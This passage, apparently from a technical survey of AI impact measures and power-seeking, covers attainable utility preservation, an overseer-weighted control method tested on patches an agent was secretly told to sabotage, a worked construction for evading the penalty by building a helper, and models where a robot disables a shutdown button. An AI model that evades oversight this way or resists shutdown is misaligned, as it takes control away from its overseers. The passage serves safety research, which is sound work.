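| Build patterns, with more green cells around | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The experiments also included a "naive" penalty for any difference between the current screen and the initial one. On the second and third tasks, it prevented more side effects than AUP, though the agent earned less reward. Nothing in these levels would have changed without the agent, so the naive penalty closely tracked the side-effect score. On the fourth task, where the world changes by itself, the naive agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage was therefore clearest on this task, which is closer to most settings where people would want to use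 such a method.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same default settings gave 98% of PPO's reward with just over half its side effects, compared with 28% in the main comparison. Results also varied with the set of levels generated. In the main comparison, agents were trained and tested on the same eight levels. In further runs on the first task, some with a new level in every episode, even AUP's worst configuration had fewer side effects than PPO.

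Increasing λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and with larger values it stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals worsened the results, which were poor with four or eight goals. In the gridworlds, more goals had meant fewer side effects. The difference surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not find the cause.

They suspect that one goal was enough because destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for a wide range of goals, including whichever one they pick. But they also suggest that the penalty may act as a "shaping reward", an extra signal that happens to guide learning in a useful direction, because AUP agents learned the task faster than PPO on some levels. If so, part of the improvement may have little to do with preserving abilities.

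### What learned values leave out

The definition of AUP uses optimal Q-values, but the SafeLife agent had only a network's estimates of them. Turner and colleagues prove that, in a small enough world, the learned penalty converges to the one in the definition if the agent keeps exploring indefinitely. This guarantee does not cover a network trained for a million steps in a game with billions of states.

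Optimal values have a convenient property that the estimates may lack. If an agent can get from each of two states to the other within k steps, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

With the SafeLife setting of γ = 0.97, this is 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step, 8.8 for a change that takes ten, and never more than about 33. AUP should therefore let an agent move a crate out of its way but penalise it heavily for wedging the crate in a corner. The result assumes the agent would know how to move the crate back.

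Suppose the robot at the Dock can push a crate against the workshop door and block it permanently. With optimal values, this lowers the value of the Workshop goal from 7.36 to 0, so the penalty is 7.36, or 0.42 after scaling. But if the robot never learned how to use the door and believes it is locked, it already estimates that the Workshop goal has a value of 0 from the Dock. Pushing the crate doesn't change that estimate, so the penalty is 0, even though the owner can no longer use the workshop.

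Gains can go unpenalised for the same reason. If an agent acquires a password or a second computer before it has learned what to do with one, its estimates won't change. In SafeLife, the researchers fixed the auxiliary network before the agent began training with the penalty, so the penalty measured abilities that network had learned in a million steps, regardless of what the agent learned afterwards. The penalty is therefore closer to suboptimal POWER, which uses the policies an agent would actually follow, than to POWER itself.

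The future-tasks experiments give the most direct evidence of how much this matters. Krakovna and colleagues ran their method with exact future-task values and again with a neural network's estimates. The table shows side effects per episode. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins among boxes, which it can push into places where it can't retrieve them.

| World | No penalty | Exact values | Learned values |
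|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 |

The agent caused no side effects with exact values, but with learned values it produced between an eighth and a third of the side effects an unpenalised agent caused. That share grew as the worlds became more complicated. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the learned version also used a lower discount rate. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, so only the learned version can be used in larger worlds.

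Errors in the estimates can also lead to penalties for harmless actions. If two actions are equivalent but the network's estimates for them differ slightly, taking the absolute value of the difference produces a penalty whichever estimate is higher. Turner and colleagues found that more complicated auxiliary rewards were harder to learn and tended to come with more side effects. They also note that an agent may affect distant parts of the world in ways that its auxiliary values don't reflect. Even exact values would measure only the agent's own abilities, not those of a helper it builds.

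### Overseers in place of optimal values

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to agents built on language models. They identify three limits of the original method: it requires optimal Q-values for the auxiliary goals, it has no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

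Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, keeps the shape of the penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers. An overseer can be anything that assigns a number to an action, such as a smaller language model that rates how suspicious it looks. Let q_i(s, a) be overseer i's score, a₀ a cautious baseline action, and U(s, a) the main agent's own rating. The system picks the action with the highest value of

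U(s, a) − λ · Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

After each action, the system learns how much harm ℓ the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusts λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so the system settles at about one harmful action in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm stays below α plus a term proportional to 1/t, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

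The test used 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the agent had a secret instruction to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch in ten calls, with only four random files from the project provided in each call. The least thorough patch was the baseline. U was the number of turns the agent had been allowed, divided by 12.

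| Rule | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved | Coin toss with the same share of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The rate of flaws follows the target closely. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the expected result of ignoring the overseers and using a biased coin to choose between the baseline and the most thorough patch. At α = 0.05, the overseers solve about two more issues out of 300 than the coin would. The coin requires knowing the 55% figure in advance, while the system finds a suitable λ without it. But most of the safety in this experiment came from falling back on the baseline, not from the overseers recognising bad patches.

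The results were better in two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks unethical choices. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the unrestrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. With α = 0.15, the violation rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. In *Pendragon Rising*, α = 0.10 reduced the violation rate from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. These games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action a language model judged to involve the fewest violations. The system therefore started with a good estimate of which action was least harmful. An agent in a new setting may not have such an estimate.

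A smaller experiment shows that AUP's fixed weight λ is a weakness when the environment changes. Both methods in it use optimal Q-values, which isolates the effect of adjusting λ. An agent crosses a grid where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent disturbed animals on 22.5% of steps and earned a total reward of 62. With an adjustable λ, it earned 70 at nearly the same rate of disturbance, because it moved more freely in winter.

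If overseers' scores replace the Q-values, the penalty measures changes in attainable utility only if the overseers happen to score what the agent could achieve afterwards. A reviewer's suspicion of a patch does not estimate this. The replacement also does not solve the blocked-door problem, because the guarantee assumes that every action other than the baseline receives some penalty. If a harmful action offers at most B more utility than the baseline, and the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline by at least κ in total, then λ = B/κ is enough to prevent it. As κ approaches zero, the required λ grows without limit, and long before κ reaches zero, the agent refuses nearly everything the overseers do notice. If κ is exactly zero, as it was for the robot that thought the door was locked, no value of λ helps.

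λ also rises only after the system has observed some harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method for controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. This limitation applies to an agent that permanently disables its off switch, because it needs to do so only once.

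## An agent that builds a helper: ability that the penalty does not see

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) failed in the blocked workshop door case because the robot's estimates were wrong, but it can also fail when every value is exact. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed how in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), a post first titled "Attainable utility has a subagent problem". The AUP penalty depends on what the agent itself could attain. An agent can therefore build a helper, keep its own abilities as they were, and let the helper do things for which the agent would have received a large penalty.

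### A corridor with teleporters

Armstrong's robot earns a reward of 1 when a robot first presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can jump to any square from then on. Reaching a teleporter represents becoming very powerful. The designers want to prevent this, so they add one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 when the robot first stands on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting. The closer the robot is to a teleporter, the more value it can attain for this goal.

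At the start, the robot is two moves from a teleporter, so it could reach the red button in two moves and a jump. With γ = 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.9³ = 0.729. It can avoid any penalty by zigzagging along the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. Suppose this walk takes 30 turns, and the robot can spend five turns assembling a helper from parts lying next to it, switching it on in the fifth. The helper then needs two moves and a jump to reach the blue button.

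| Robot's action | Q for the red button | Q if it does nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps towards a teleporter | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.073 |
| Walks on, staying two moves away | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Adds a part to the helper | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Switches the helper on | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Does nothing from then on | same as doing nothing | – | 0 |

Building the helper incurs no penalty because the robot stays where it is, and its quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter. Afterwards the robot does nothing. The penalty compares the robot's action with doing nothing, so it is zero by definition, whatever the helper does.

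The robot has three ways to get the blue button pressed. The last column gives the total discounted penalty after scaling but before multiplying by the weight λ.

| Plan | Turns | Discounted reward | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the teleporter itself | 3 | 0.729 | 0.211 |
| Build the helper | 8 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Walk | 30 | 0.042 | 0 |

With a small λ, the robot uses the teleporter. Once λ exceeds about 1.4, it builds the helper. No value of λ makes it walk, since walking and building have the same penalty and building earns ten times as much. Increasing λ, the designers' usual way to make an AUP agent more cautious, only causes the helper to teleport instead of the robot.

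The penalty doesn't count the ability gained through the helper, even when the optimal values are correct. The robot could reach the red button in three turns with or without the helper. In the lottery and vault examples, optimal values were misleading because the agent couldn't find the best policy. Here, a more capable agent is more likely to exploit the gap in the penalty, because it has to find a way to build the helper without changing its own optimal values.

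A powerful helper would normally change what the robot can attain, for instance because it could carry the robot to the red button. Armstrong gets around this by programming the helper to respond to what the robot does. If the robot pursues an auxiliary goal, the helper assists or hinders it just enough to keep the attainable utility constant. If the robot does anything else, the helper pursues the main goal. The helper could even dismantle the robot, provided it had committed to teleporting the robot to the red button two turns after being asked. The penalty calculation includes this option even though the robot never uses it.

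### What the agent is compared with

Turner and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that step so that an agent wouldn't rescue a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt. This stepwise baseline also lets the penalty vanish once the helper is running. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong points out that the same thing happens with any measure of impact. If the robot does nothing, the actual state and the baseline state are identical, so the distance between them is zero however one defines distance.

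Victoria Krakovna, who had developed relative reachability, replied that a one-step comparison misses all delayed effects, with or without helpers. The standard remedy is to simulate further steps of inaction after each action. This doesn't help in the corridor, because the robot is two moves from a teleporter in both simulated futures. Krakovna attributed the failure to two features of the example. The auxiliary goal rewards only the robot's own arrival on the red button, and the helper never goes there. If the goal counted any robot and the helper pressed the red button, the simulation would include that event and the robot would be penalized for it.

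Designers could therefore choose auxiliary goals that any helper would affect. Krakovna suggested a goal of reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed. If the robot does nothing in a still world, the state never changes, but an active helper changes it by moving. Armstrong answered that the penalty for building a helper must also be larger than the penalty for other useful plans. This is a serious problem for Krakovna's goal in particular, because almost anything useful the robot did would also change the state.

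With the longer simulation, the stepwise baseline works like a comparison with permanent inaction that starts when the robot creates the helper. This restores some of the penalty's effect, and how much depends on whether it penalizes losing abilities or gaining them.

### Whose ability counts

In a second world of Armstrong's, the robot starts eight moves from the red button and can walk to it. The auxiliary goal is now met when any robot presses the red button. The baseline is the world in which the robot never acted, where its attainable utility stays at 0.9⁸ = 0.430. To avoid a penalty for gaining ability, the robot must stay at least eight moves from the red button, so it has to take a winding 28-turn route to the blue one. A helper can go straight to the blue button in nine turns, so building one is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

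The helper's route passes right beside the red button. When the helper gets there, the two machines together could attain 0.9 for the auxiliary goal if the helper turned aside. But the helper is programmed to go straight on and ignores orders, so the robot alone can still attain only 0.430. The penalty is therefore zero, although the pair's ability has risen by 0.47.

Armstrong proves in general terms why only one half of AUP gives way. Let B be the baseline value for some goal, V_A what the agent could attain given how the helper would respond, and V_pair what the two could attain if both pursued the goal. V_pair is at least as large as V_A, so

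max(0, B − V_pair) ≤ max(0, B − V_A)

max(0, V_pair − B) ≥ max(0, V_A − B)

By the first line, a limit on the agent's losses also limits the pair's losses, but by the second, a limit on the agent's gains doesn't limit the pair's gains. The pair is still restricted in one way, because the reward that the two machines actually produce for the auxiliary goal can't exceed V_A, the most that the agent could attain. If the helper's only route led across the red button, V_A would rise towards 1 as the helper approached, because the agent could attain the goal just by waiting. The rule therefore restricts using an ability rather than gaining it, so in the first world a helper may acquire the power to teleport as long as it keeps off the red button.

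The table summarises Armstrong's results for a helper that is already running.

| What the designers penalise | Compared with doing nothing now | Compared with never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world itself | no restraint | full restraint |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | no restraint | full restraint |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | no restraint | little restraint |

The first row covers measures that don't mention the agent's abilities. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes one that Armstrong helped design. It tracks billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalises deviations from what they would otherwise have been. Changes to these facts incur the same penalty whether the agent or a helper makes them. But the designers have to choose facts that harm would alter and harmless changes would not. The right-hand column also has a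 drawback, because comparing the world with one where the agent never acted gives the agent a reason to undo its own useful work. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can do severe harm if people have since made decisions that rely on it.

AUP was meant to stop agents from gaining power, so the "full restraint" on losses is less reassuring than it looks. Naiff and Goel argue that power gained through a helper weakens this restraint too, because a sufficiently powerful agent can do a great deal of damage without losing its ability to reach other states.

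A penalty on gains also favours a helper that the robot can't control. If the robot in the second world could order its helper onto the red button, V_A would be 0.9 and the robot would be penalised for the gain. A penalty on losses favours a helper that the robot can control. If the robot is 15 moves from the red button and has to give its own legs to the helper, its attainable utility drops from 0.206 to 0 unless the helper will press the button when told to. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) argues that penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility should lead it to build only helpers it can easily stop or redirect, at least where resources are limited and the future is uncertain. AUP penalises both gains and losses, so the helper has to be obedient and slow. For example, if the baseline is eight moves, the robot could build a helper that takes exactly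 eight turns to carry out the order.

To include the helper's abilities in the penalty, we would need a way to recognise a helper. Armstrong replaces the helper with a boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button. The boulder's momentum prevents it from turning aside to the red button, just as the helper's programming does. If a measure counts what the helper "could" do, we need a reason to treat the two cases differently.

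### Penalising progress on the main goal

Turner accepted that an agent could make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its real power, and in a reply to Armstrong's post called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". A month later, Turner proposed a revision for highly capable agents. An agent gains power to achieve its own goal, so Turner dropped the auxiliary goals and penalised the agent for becoming better able to achieve the main one. A helper that kept this measured ability low would also limit the reward the agent could get.

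Several further changes led to the formula

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · max(V\*_after a − V\*_after ∅, 0) / (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅))

All the values on the right-hand side are optimal values for the main goal R. The numerator is the gain in future attainable utility compared with one step of inaction. It leaves out immediate reward, so the agent can collect reward that is already within reach. The penalty no longer counts losses, because a cautious agent will often pass up chances to do better at its task. The denominator is the value lost by wasting a step, and it keeps the penalty large even when the agent is already so powerful that its values barely change. If the denominator is zero, inaction is optimal and the agent does nothing.

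Turner tested the formula in Correction, the gridworld with an off switch. The original model-free agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, while the revised one did so only up to 0.125. Krakovna objected that a single gridworld was far too little evidence, and that the revision gave up AUP's original purpose. Preserving the ability to achieve random goals tends to make an agent leave vases and green cells alone, a reason that disappears when the agent is penalised only for getting better at its own task. Krakovna imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalised for reading biology textbooks, but not for accidentally starting a pandemic that left its ability to design viruses unchanged.

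The formula also discourages anything that takes more than one step. Suppose a robot has to walk 30 squares to a button, with no teleporters and no helper. Each step before the last brings it closer but earns no reward, and at γ = 0.9 the penalty for each is λ/γ, or 1.11λ. The discounted penalties for the whole walk total about 10.6λ, while the discounted reward at the end is less than 0.05. The robot sets out only if λ is below about 0.004, and then the penalty is too weak to restrain much else.

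Rohin Shah reached a similar conclusion algebraically. In a deterministic world that stays the same when the agent does nothing, a version of the penalty with constant scaling is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to subtracting λ(1 − γ)V\*(s) from the agent's reward for each state it visits. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from reaching good states in proportion to how good they are. Shah thought this was closer to telling the agent to settle for less than to limiting its power. Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will be fired for expanding capacity. Shah asked whether repairing a machine, lengthening shifts or finding better steel would count as expansion. Turner had no definition that settled such cases.

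The revised penalty doesn't stop the robot from building the helper either. In the corridor with teleporters, the robot's best plan for the blue button is to teleport there itself, which is worth 0.729. Building the helper leaves this value unchanged at every step, so the new penalty is also zero.

Armstrong also described a way around the formula, which another reader, Ofer, had pointed out first. It works when building the helper is the robot's best plan. Suppose again that the work takes five turns and the helper needs three more to reach the button. The robot first programs the helper to delay everything for one turn before setting off if it is finished on time, and to leave at once if it is finished a turn late. Either way, the button is pressed on turn nine. Continuing to build is therefore never better than pausing for a turn, so the robot never incurs a penalty. The trick lowers its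 discounted reward from 0.430 to 0.387.

Turner initially gave a 65% chance that penalising an agent's gains on its own goal was the better approach for superhuman systems, but later came to think that penalising average gains across many goals gave more sensible incentives. That brings back the auxiliary goals, so Armstrong's original construction applies again. It is unclear how often the construction would work outside hand-built examples. Each additional auxiliary goal gives the helper another value to hold steady, and Krakovna expected well-chosen goals to limit the problem. But Armstrong thought an intelligent helper could satisfy many constraints at once, and the helper only has to make the total penalty lower than that of other useful plans.

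Turner did agree with Armstrong's more general diagnosis, which doesn't involve helpers. AUP measures what the agent could attain if it switched to another goal, and an agent can change that measurement by restricting its own future actions. In the world with the 28-turn detour, a robot that locked its wheels so it couldn't turn while moving could roll straight past the red button to the blue one. Its attainable utility for the red button would never rise, because it could no longer steer there. Naiff and Goel also regard helpers as one case of a wider problem, and note that instead of building a helper, an agent could persuade a person to do the work.

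## Two agents on one grid: whose optimal policy counts

In Armstrong's corridor, the robot's attainable utility had no definite value until Armstrong specified how the helper would respond to the robot. POWER has the same problem whenever a second agent shares the world. Its definition assumes fixed transition probabilities, but the second agent may act in many ways, and the best the first agent could do depends on how the second one acts.

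Suppose a person and a robot reach a doorway wide enough for only one of them. Each can go now or wait a turn, and the robot can also park in the doorway permanently. Getting through now is worth 1 and getting through late is worth 0.4. If both go now, they collide and neither gets through. The person is equally likely to want to cross or to stay in the room, and staying is worth 1 whatever the robot does.

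| What the robot does | Person's best result if they want to cross | Person's best result if they want to stay | Person's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes now | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Parks in the doorway | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Assuming that the robot also acts optimally doesn't determine how much the person gets. If both want to cross, the robot does best to wait when the person goes and to go when the person waits. Each of these pairs of actions is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own action. The person gets 1 in one equilibrium and 0.4 in the other.

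### POWER against a fixed strategy

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, make the other players' behaviour an input to the definition. In their games, each player privately draws a goal, and then all players act at once. A strategy specifies what a player does for each goal. Player i's POWER is

POWER(i, σ) = E[max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

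where tᵢ is the player's goal, aᵢ is the player's action, σ₋ᵢ is everyone else's strategies, and fᵢ is the reward the player can expect. Each row of the doorway table is this calculation for a different robot strategy. Turner had first thought of power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts. At the doorway that would always give 0.5, as if every robot parked there. The newer definition avoids this, but adamShimi, a commenter, pointed out that it requires working out what the other players will do.

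Their main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, so that one player can gain only if others lose. In such a game,

Σ POWER(i, σ) ≥ c

and the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. A player's best reply earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy, and the actual rewards add up to c.

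In a two-player game, one player hides in the left or right room and the other searches one room. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

| Hider | Searcher | Hider's POWER | Searcher's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Always right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always left | Tosses a coin | ½ | 1 | 1½ |
| Tosses a coin | Tosses a coin | ½ | ½ | 1 |

When the hider switches from always hiding on the left to choosing a side by coin toss, the hider's POWER stays at ½ and the searcher's falls from 1 to ½. Stavrianos and Turner conclude that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, which fits the intuition that advanced agents compete for resources.

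Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, found it strange that the players' total POWER rises as they all play worse. Turner replied that this reflects something real, because better players leave fewer mistakes to exploit. That is true of the hider, but the effect depends on assuming optimality. In the first row, the searcher has a POWER of 1 even though it loses every game. If we credit players only with what their own strategies earn, as suboptimal POWER does, the sum is c at every level of skill. The extra POWER in the first two rows comes from best replies that the players could make but don't, like the winning ticket that the shopper could have bought.

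The theorem also covers only players with completely opposed interests. Stavrianos conjectured that POWER is scarce in other games too, but expected no such scarcity when all players share the same rewards. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, treats completely opposed interests and shared rewards as the two extremes of a more general relationship. Stavrianos's post on Turner's website now has a warning at the top that treating reward functions as an AI's goals is a misconception about training. The theorem still holds because it takes the players' goals as given, but the warning matters to anyone who wants to apply it to a trained system.

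### The human learns first, then the AI

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, who posts as simonsdsuo, avoided having to choose between equilibria by fixing the order in which the agents learn. In experiments at the company Gladstone AI, reported in *Instrumental convergence* (2022), they assumed that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem to the AI to stand still.

They began with an AI that moves at random, and computed the human's optimal policy π_H for each of many reward functions. Then they froze those policies and computed the AI's optimal policy π_A against each one. Finally, they put both agents in the same world and averaged the results over pairs of reward functions:

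POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s, γ | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

The AI's POWER has the same form but uses the AI's own values and rewards. The AI's policy is optimal in the final world. The human's policy was optimal only while the AI moved at random, so the human's POWER is calculated under a suboptimal policy.

To vary how closely the agents' goals agree, they drew identical rewards for both agents with probability β and independent rewards otherwise, which makes β the correlation between the agents' rewards. They then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states.

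On a 3 × 3 grid, the two agents can be in 81 pairs of positions. When they had identical goals, they had identical POWER. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI could use the centre more effectively for both. With independent goals, the human had less POWER wherever the AI had more room to move, and the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. This correlation rose to zero only when β reached about 0.2. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

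They found it again in a maze with 31 open squares, this time using only independent goals. They tested the maze with and without a rule that the agents can't occupy the same square. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Agents | Can share a square | Can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

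In one comparison, the short-sighted human had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI was next to it in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where the AI had more options. When the agents were not allowed to share a square, the human's POWER was lower with the AI next to it (0.640) than with the AI at the junction (0.651), because an adjacent AI blocked the human's way. Both agents now lost POWER by being adjacent, so their preferences over positions became a little more alike.

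For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The AI's POWER was highest, and the human's was low, when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from sealing the exit. The advantage of blocking appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

### Where the conflict comes from

The negative correlations arise partly from how the experiments define goals. Harris and Suo gave each pair of positions its own random reward, so whenever the AI moves one square, the human faces new rewards on every square. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other, and the correlation between their POWER across all 961 pairs of positions would be exactly zero. The figures of −0.54 and −0.32, and the −0.5 on the small grid, therefore come entirely from goals that depend on the other agent's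 position. People do have such goals, but rarely ones in which every combination of positions has its own unrelated value.

The blocked corridor is better evidence of conflict, because there the AI can physically stop the human. Once the AI stands at the exit, no policy gets the human out. But when the AI is two steps away, a human who expected to be trapped might leave in time. The human in the experiment learned its policy around an AI that moved at random, so it had no reason to expect a deliberate block. Its low POWER when the AI is two steps away partly reflects that outdated policy.

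Freezing the human's policy can help the human. Suppose a person who wants to cross at the doorway has learned by interacting with a robot that picks among its three actions at random. Going now earns 0.33 on average and waiting earns 0.27, so the person learns to go. A robot that wants to cross and optimises against this frozen policy has to wait, and the person gets 1. The person's inability to adapt works as a commitment, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

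The same procedure fails badly in the hiding game. If hiding successfully is worth 1 in the left room and 0.9 in the right, the hider's best response to a searcher who picks rooms at random is to go left every time. An optimal searcher then always wins. If both could adapt, the hider would randomize between the rooms and average about 0.47.

In the experiments, the AI's POWER hardly changed with the human's position. Harris and Suo attribute this to how efficiently the AI exploits a predictable human. This result, too, may not hold if the human keeps learning. In early tests, the outcome depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human was learning. Harris and Suo say they based their conclusions on "anecdotal examples" rather than "a systematic investigation".

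Harris later released the code as POWERplay. It measures POWER rather than behaviour, though *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) cites it as evidence that researchers have measured power-seeking in small gridworlds. A negative correlation means that positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less. It doesn't measure how often an AI with a particular goal would move to a position that reduces the human's POWER, and the college example showed that an agent with a known goal often does better to pass up POWER.

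In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how a trained assistant affects a bystander. They trained the assistant to help one user in a 5 × 5 grid shared with the bystander, using a reward that didn't include the bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment over three steps with what it would be under a randomly acting assistant. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind with two objectives. Depending on the kind and objective, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts.

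The paper's definition counts any loss, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score 50%, and six of the eight rates lie between 31% and 61%. The 96% rate, which is much harder to dismiss, came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps and was trained to infer the user's goal and help with it. When an assistant with the same ability was trained to maximise the user's empowerment, it disempowered the bystander in only 27% of layouts. Yang and colleagues suspect that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to be removed, while the second already accounted for them when estimating the user's empowerment.

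The conflict here doesn't come from goals about where the bystander stands, but the bystander is still a fixed path-planning program that never learns to avoid the assistant. The paper leaves adaptive bystanders for future work.

### People who err, follow habits and adapt

Heitzig and Potham, whose 2025 measure of human power allows for habits and mistakes, also compute the human's policy before the robot's. The human in their model has fixed beliefs about what other people will do and expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out by a binding commitment. The robot then calculates how well the human would do under its actual policy, which may be better for the human than the one they expect.

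Suppose the person at the doorway has no habits and never errs. If the robot commits only to not parking, a person who wants to cross fears a collision, waits, and gets 0.4. If the robot commits to waiting, the person goes and gets 1. With the exponent ζ = 2, as in the menu example, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the person 0.21 bits of power in the first case and 1 bit in the second. They assume this pessimism because it gives the robot a reason to make its behaviour predictable, and they don't claim that people are this pessimistic.

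In their 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham reject the assumption that people play a best reply to the robot's policy, since people can't see that policy. They instead model how people respond to what the robot has done so far. Such a person falls between the frozen human of the Gladstone experiments and a player in a Nash equilibrium.

If a person can make mistakes, it can be better for the robot to confirm an order before obeying it. Suppose the person has a 10% chance of error each time they give or confirm an order, and the discount rate is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again whenever the order and the confirmation differ, the chance rises to 0.964. Asking for a second confirmation lowers it to 0.958 because of the extra delay. If the person never made mistakes, confirmation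 would only add delay.

Rewarding a robot for human power doesn't remove its reasons to resist shutdown. In another of their examples, the person has a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can disable either. For most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive the person of the robot's help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press the buttons too often or considers its help too valuable to interrupt. A robot that overestimates how much people gain from its help might disable both.

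## Montezuma's Revenge: replacing optimality with retargetability

The proofs about "most" goals need an agent that follows a reward when it moves to a different ending. Turner and Tadepalli saw that an agent can do this without being optimal, and rebuilt the theory on this weaker property, which they call retargetability.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" describes a decision procedure by a function p(X | θ), the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter is usually a reward function, but it can be anything that someone could permute. In one of the paper's examples it is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man goes to the ghost on 1 and to the fruit on any other number. The procedure can also be a whole training process that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Retargetability is then a property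 of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policies it produces.

### The counting proof

Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

For an optimal Pac-Man, swapping the rewards of the ghost and the cherry is such a permutation. Under simple retargetability, at least as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A.

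A stronger property gives a ratio. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, we can choose n permutations φ₁ to φₙ that meet three conditions for every setting θ in the orbit that favours A:

1. Each permuted setting φᵢ·θ favours B.
2. Each permuted setting is one that the designer could use, meaning that it belongs to the set Θ of allowed parameters.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

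According to Theorem 3.6 of the paper, every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. To prove this, suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to them gives k settings that favour B, all different because a permutation can't send two settings to the same one. Applying φ₂ gives k more, and by condition 3 none of them has appeared before. Together, the n permutations give nk different settings that favour B.

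Condition 3 is easy to overlook. With the numbers from 1 to 6, swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers gives five different settings that lead to the fruit, so the ratio is 5 to 1. If instead 1, 2 and 3 lead to the ghost and 4, 5 and 6 lead to the fruit, there are two permutations that each turn every ghost setting into a fruit setting. One swaps 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6, and the other swaps 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and 3 with 4. Both produce the same three fruit settings, so the ratio is only 1 to 1.

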